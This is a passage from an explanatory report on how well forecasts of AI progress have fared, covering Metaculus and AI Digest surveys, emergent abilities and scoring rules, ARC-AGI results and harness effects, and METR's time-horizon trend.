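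In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested these 69 forecasts for bias by checking where each actual result fell within the forecast range. If forecasts are unbiased, results should fall as often in the bottom tenth of the range as in any other tenth. The forecasts passed this test as a whole, but not when broken down by subject. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on computing hardware and publication counts. They may also have slightly overestimated the economic indicators, although that difference could be due to chance.

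One interpretation is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto doubts that the data can support this interpretation. One hardware measure was total performance on a list of the world's top supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT.

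The forecasts were poor overall, scoring better than an equal probability for every value in the allowed range only 70% of the time and well below the Metaculus average for questions of this type. Forecasts on questions resolving in about two years were no less accurate than those on questions resolving within a year. When a result fell below the median forecast, it was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. An earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak signs that forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

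Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split by subject. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones, and by 2023 their forecasts had proved reasonably accurate overall. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress had been slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Forecasts from the mid-2022 survey were less accurate. Researchers expected it would be years before AI could write a school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months of the survey.

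### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The survey's five benchmarks all have some connection to automating AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that a human expert gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems.

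| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

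Two rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much higher scores, while the survey was open.

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The median forecasts for all five benchmarks were well above the starting values, and two were almost exactly right. But AI Digest recruited an unusual group of participants, mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who generally expect rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress, whatever their skill. However, the participants who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than the others.

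The two closest results make the forecasters look somewhat more accurate than they were. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the median among forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median among those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the overall figure of 40% partly averages an underestimate and an overestimate. The starting score of 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, measured only about 19% for o3.

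Revenue forecasts missed by the most. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion assumed that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the right starting figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times in one year. Many participants wrote that they were extending growth of two or three times a year, so their forecasts were far too low even though they assumed exponential growth.

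In 2025 forecasters did well on benchmarks and underestimated an important economic measure, the reverse of the pattern Prieto tentatively found in the Metaculus tournament. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. But public concern grew much less than they expected. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did not have as much good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more.

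Between a quarter and two-fifths of participants, depending on the question, added ranges that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. The ranges contained it about 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue. Most participants judged their uncertainty about the benchmarks reasonably well but were overconfident about revenue.

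### What the forecasters wrote

Some participants explained their forecasts, which helps identify specific mistakes. On Cybench, Epoch AI found that many based their numbers on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny, but companies did publish them.

Forecasters anchored on the current best score in several cases. Some people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had reasoned from the old record of 55%, apparently because they answered before the organisers added o3's score. For revenue, the outdated figure they anchored on was in the survey. The Hypermind forecasters may also have anchored when they forecast 72.5% for MMLU in 2022, since that figure allowed for little improvement over the best models of the day.

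People also overcorrected after a surprise. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst predicted that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by December, and he considered 75% a reasonable forecast. He believes he gave too much weight to o3's jump from 2% to about 25%. He had also relied on the problems' official difficulty levels, reasoning that models able to solve graduate-level problems would solve nearly all of them. But the levels did not match how hard the problems were for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

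On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasts were too high even though the pattern behind them looks good. Forecasters argued that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, that reasoning models suited the tasks, and that companies competed on this test in particular. Epoch AI still finds these arguments broadly right and is not sure why scores stopped near 81%, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in its own tests. A seven-point miss after sound reasoning may be chance, and forecasters who changed their method because of it could easily make their forecasts worse.

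New methods are the hardest of these problems to fix. A forecaster can look up the latest score and plot the trend, but nobody in mid-2021 could have predicted Minerva from a chart. Forecasters could still have asked how much effort had already gone into the benchmark. Few people had worked on MATH in 2021, so one serious attempt could raise the record a lot. By 2025 several companies were competing on SWE-bench Verified, and one new idea could improve the score less.

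### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute is surveying a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters every month for three years to build a record of the same people's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's design. Most of the questions are about later years and have not resolved yet.

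As with MATH, an early result exceeded the panel's forecast. The panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey, about four years earlier than the panel expected. This question was chosen for comment from a large set because its result was striking, so a fair assessment of the panel will also need to include questions with less striking results.

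In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Good forecasters should update after being wrong, but they can overcorrect, as the 2025 FrontierMath forecasts showed.

Readers can misinterpret the panel's results if they don't check exactly what each question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to its account of a question on scenarios of AI progress. The institute had asked panel members to predict how others would later judge the matter, rather than how likely each scenario was.

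A linear forecast did well on ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems and superforecasters predict the same future events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in the AI systems' scores and projected parity with superforecasters in about a year. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems had probably reached parity by July 2026. The forecast was a few months too late, though the date of parity is still provisional because the margins of error overlap, more questions have yet to resolve, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

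The panel also made forecasts about ForecastBench, and the reporting of these caused another dispute. Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to a summary that called them "bullish" about AI overtaking them. It argues that the full report was much more qualified.

Forecasts for 2026 as a whole, including those in AI Digest's new survey, cannot be scored until the year ends, but some individual predictions have resolved early. *Hurtling through 2026* checks its author's predictions at mid-year. One of the more cautious was that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem, which several systems did in July. No system had fulfilled one of the more ambitious predictions, that AI would turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure game with ten hours of play as good as one of the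 author's favourites.

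## Emergent abilities and ARC-AGI: scores that stay flat and then jump

The surprise on MATH came from a new method, but task scores can also jump when developers simply make a model bigger. On some tasks, models of several sizes do no better than guessing, and then a larger one does much better. The models' average prediction error falls steadily over the same range of sizes, so they are improving even while their task scores stay flat.

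Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Developers measure its error as the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.105.

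Scaling laws describe how the average loss falls as models grow. In the simplest form, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and c and a are positive constants:

L(N) = (c/N)^a

Each time N grows by a given factor, the loss falls by the same proportion. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves span a factor of more than ten million.

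### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against training compute, the curve stays near the level of guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

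| Task | Model | Parameters | Operations in training when scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Mathematical word problems, with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
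| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The thresholds depend on the model as well as the task. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic with about a fifth of the compute that LaMDA needed. Chinchilla did better than random guessing on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, though with similar compute. Better training data can also lower a threshold.

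People can easily misread a flat score, as happened with Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later scored well above guessing with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

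### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. A p of 0.80 gives a success rate of 11%, 0.90 gives 35%, 0.95 gives 60% and 0.99 gives 90%. Raising accuracy per token by about a quarter therefore raises the success rate more than eightfold.

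At lower per-token accuracies, the task score stays close to zero. A model that gets half the tokens right gets only one ten-token answer in 1,024 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

The next table applies this to an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. The probability of a correct token is e^(−L), where L is the loss.

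| Relative size | Loss per token | Tokens right | Ten-token answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

A forecaster who had only the first two task scores and added the same gain for each tenfold increase would predict about 7% for the largest model, while one who had the losses would predict 61%. In this example, minus the logarithm of the success rate is ten times the loss, so it also follows a power law and forms a straight line on a log-log chart. Longer answers move that line up without changing its slope. The forecaster could therefore measure success on short answers, where small models already score above zero, and work out when models will succeed on longer ones.

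Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so they tested the idea on actual models. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance on longer answers jumped sharply when they gave credit only for fully correct answers. When they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Only four model sizes were available, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, which would make even a moderately steep curve look like a sudden jump.

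Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model earns the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which squares the gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

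They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires the whole answer to match exactly. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules overall. Some cases may also be due to chance, since the tasks, metrics and model families give at least 88,000 combinations in which a sharp curve could appear.

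The most direct demonstration used image models, for which nobody had reported such jumps. The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a cut-off they chose, the count jumped suddenly, as if the larger networks had gained a new ability.

### Using a smooth measure in advance

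Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper concludes more narrowly that some reported abilities appear to be artefacts of scoring, and it explicitly does not rule out real ones. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

To forecast a jump, one needs a smooth measure before it happens, not just one that explains it afterwards. Wei and colleagues had already checked the loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise. An addition problem has one correct string of digits, and a formula links token errors to wrong sums. But many different programs can solve the same coding task, and one that closely resembles a correct program may still not run,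 so similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to success.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an attacker who nearly finds a security hole has gained nothing. In the ten-token example, success rises from 14% to 61% as the share of correct tokens rises from 82% to 95%. A user would reasonably say the smaller model can't do the task and the larger one usually can. Better metrics can make that change more predictable without making it smaller.

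In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had related loss to task scores. After they transformed the loss, scores on 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or suddenly jumped. Emergence is thus one of several reasons a forecast of task scores from loss can fail.

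The forecast also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 did when they measured it on program code. Of ten tasks shared by two projects, three showed different trends in the two projects. On one of these, a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell with scale in one project and improved steadily in the other.

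Some of these failures may have simple causes. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Another project, whose models covered a wider range, did find a trend. The first project's models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may help.

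*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size and design. The loss is therefore useful to a developer who is scaling up one recipe, but much less useful to outsiders, who compare models from several companies that seldom publish their training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a more flexible model that uses richer inputs, partly to capture tasks on which scores fall before they rise.

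Forecasters can also average scores over many tasks. In a 2024 study, David Owen found that an S-curve could predict combined scores on large collections of tasks, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) adds that his errors shrank as he included more models. He predicted scores on individual tasks much less accurately. If scores on different tasks jump at different model sizes, the average rises fairly smoothly, so a forecaster can know roughly how many tasks the next model will master without knowing which ones.

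### Six ways to forecast an agent's score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting the best benchmark score achieved by AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two use an S-curve to forecast the score directly. The other four use a straight line to forecast a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

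They tried two general measures. One is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks. Elo has no maximum, so it can keep rising after the benchmarks have saturated, but it only measures a model relative to the others in the pool.

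Compute needed a correction, because companies often train small models on more data than is efficient in order to make them cheap to run. With N parameters and D training tokens, a standard scaling law gives the loss as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model gets, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers calculated each model's loss from this formula, then found the least compute that could have produced the same loss.

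The test of the methods used 38 models, divided by release date into four groups, and six benchmarks. Each method was fitted to the first group to forecast the second, then to the first two to forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points for the best models of each period.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
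|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date did better than compute with either general measure. It reflects both growing compute and better algorithms, though it has no direct effect on ability. The team used the route from date through Elo for its real forecasts because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating, while many lacked the scores needed for PC-1. The gap between 9.5 and 8.2 is too small to matter much, given that there were so few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months.

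They then forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent with basic tools, and another assumed the best publicly known agent software. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified and the best public one solved 62.2%. Epoch AI collected the results below for the AI Digest survey at the end of 2025.

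| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agent | AI Digest survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are top scores, so the fair comparison is with the best-agent forecasts. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the central forecast was that agents would match the human expert score of 1 around December 2026, but they passed it about a year earlier. That was still inside the team's 95% range, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the result was likely to fall within it.

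Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted them almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models, and the RE-Bench data came from tests that made little effort to get the best out of the models. Both explanations fit the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but neither fits the miss on SWE-bench Verified, where the survey participants made almost the same mistake. The statistical method and the survey were within four points of each other on the first two benchmarks, so the method's main advantage there was that anyone could check how it worked.

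### ARC-AGI: new methods instead of larger models

Scores on Word in Context stayed flat until Google built a bigger model, but bigger models hardly raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising earlier puzzles should not help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

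ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which take people about five minutes to work out. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out both the rules and the goal.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| 1 | Before the 2024 contest | Best entry so far | 33% |
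| 1 | December 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| 1 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53.0% |
| 2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
| 2 | End of 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores come from different hidden sets of puzzles, and contest entries had to run on limited computing power, so small differences between rows mean little. The sources also disagree about the early years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports the 33%, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts performance below 20% until 2024.

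The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, without using a language model. Most entries worked in a similar way for the next three years. The gains of 2024 came from using neural networks to guide the search for a program and from test-time training, in which a system trains a little further on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models also began to solve the puzzles around then. Language models that answered without reasoning or further training still did poorly, even the newest ones in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

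Small systems give further evidence that size was not the main obstacle. The winner of the 2025 contest on version 2 used a model with 4 billion parameters. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with 75 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3, solved about 76% of the public puzzles of version 1. Cognizant designed the model around the grid format, trained it only on ARC data and measured the score itself. The model solved only about 17% of version 2. The result shows that the right method can replace scale on one kind of puzzle, but it doesn't show that a small model would have comparable abilities elsewhere.

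Some of the progress may reflect practice on similar puzzles. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning without being given it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the puzzles were well represented in the training data and that models may have learned from many generated puzzles. If so, the gains on versions 1 and 2 overstate how well the models handle new problems.

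### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on how few actions it takes compared with a person. For each completed level, the system earns (h/a)², where h is the number of actions the person took and a is the number the system took, with h/a capped at 1.15. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many earns about 6%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

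The squaring makes improvement look more sudden, much as the all-or-nothing score does in the ten-token example, but it can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. The foundation stops a system after five times the typical human number of actions, so any level completed in March had at least about a fifth of human efficiency. Without squaring, the March score would have been at most five times as high, or 2.5%. Because of the cap, the September score would still have been at least 54%.

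ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers a more plausible explanation. It found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. A model gets almost nothing, even if it comes close, until it can work out the rules, and then it gets most of the points. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore raise the score on many levels at once.

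Near-zero scores in March also understated what models could do. A harness is the software that passes a model each new screen and determines what it can remember. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% under the official conditions and 97.1% with a harness that outside researchers had built for games of this kind. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A forecaster would have learned more about what models could achieve by trying several harnesses than by looking at the official score, but would not have learned which games models would continue to fail.

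Astra's widely quoted score of 99.9% does not belong in the table because it comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only any notes the model writes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning switched off, while its scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting.

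News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% to support its claim that the model saturates the benchmark. The figure fairly measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, but it doesn't measure how much models improved after March, because the March scores came from tests without those features.

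### A line through the flat years

On version 1 of ARC-AGI, the best score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 33% before the 2024 contest, a little over 3 points a year. It then reached 55.5% within the year. A straight line through the first two scores predicts 36% a year later and 55.5% in about 2031. An S-curve through the same two scores does little better, reaching 55.5% around 2030. If the best score actually stayed below 20% until 2024, both forecasts would have been worse.

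*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, on version 2 of the benchmark, the 2020 contest winner's program scored 1.6%, a leading entry from the 2024 contest scored 2.5%, and o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. A line through these scores gives about 3% for the end of 2025, but that year's contest winner scored 24%. The early scores gave forecasters almost no information, because the benchmark's designers regard scores below 5% as mostly noise.

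In March 2026 there was no past trend to extend for version 3, only the scores of four companies' models, all between 0.1% and 0.5%. By late July, OpenAI's score had risen from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the same gain again would have given about 15% for the company's next major model, Astra. An S-curve, with the odds of success rising 21-fold again, would have given 64%, close to the actual 62.7%. The match was probably luck, since the calculation uses only two scores and treats each new model as an equal step. It also couldn't have been made until OpenAI published the 7.8% score, only five weeks before Astra's result.

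## The time-horizon trend: exponential, S-curve or faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which avoids both the floor and the ceiling of a percentage score. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. The shortest tasks take about a second, so even weak models get a time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Others have since found signs of an early plateau, or of faster growth, in much the same data.

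### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

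Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets the steepness, the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the model has a 50% chance of success, whatever β is. If β is 1, it has an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on one four times as long. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about ten times its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

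Finally, METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and draws a straight line through the points. With logarithms to base 2 and D as the doubling time, the line is:

log₂ h = a + (date)/D

The horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take people. It is commonly misread as the length of time the system can work on its own, which METR (2026) tries to correct. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks close to its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

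### Doubling times and two revisions

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The last column of the table shows the newer doubling times as growth per year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged collection | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
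| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Estimated growth is faster when the trend is fitted from a later starting date. The original paper had mentioned a possible acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But a later starting date leaves fewer models to fit, and only 11 leading models had time-horizon estimates from the enlarged task collection.

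The choice of tasks also affected the result. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest.

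In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which again made growth look faster. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

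### Forecasting the next model

METR's January time-horizon estimates for two Anthropic models are enough to compare linear and exponential growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The increase was 260 minutes, or a factor of 5.3, which is a doubling every 113 days if growth was exponential. Opus 4.6 was released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

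| Rule, starting from Opus 4.5 | Early February 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of minutes each day | 390 minutes | 11 hours |
| Double every 196 days | 414 minutes | 19 hours |
| Double every 113 days | 500 minutes | 50 hours |
| Double every 89 days | 565 minutes | 92 hours |

METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at 719 minutes, above every forecast in the table. The linear forecast was 46% too low and the 113-day exponential 30%. Both starting values predate the March correction, but the 719-minute figure includes it, so correcting them would probably have made the forecasts even lower. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the linear forecast would have been 308 minutes and the exponential 377.

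The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and contains all four forecasts, so this result cannot show which rule is right. The longer record is better evidence against a linear trend. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that by early March this seemed much too conservative. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 alone accounted for about 1.3 of them. She did not take the exact figure for Opus 4.6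 literally, because METR had few long tasks and had only estimated the length of many of them.

### An S-curve that had already turned

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a preprint dated 9 February 2026, fitted an S-curve to METR's values for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. If that were right, growth had been slowing for eight months by then.

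A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The fitted curve must therefore be at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200. The newest of the 15 models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, already had a time horizon of 173 minutes.

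On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR published a higher value of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, but the preprint's list of models ends just before that model. That measurement alone did not rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

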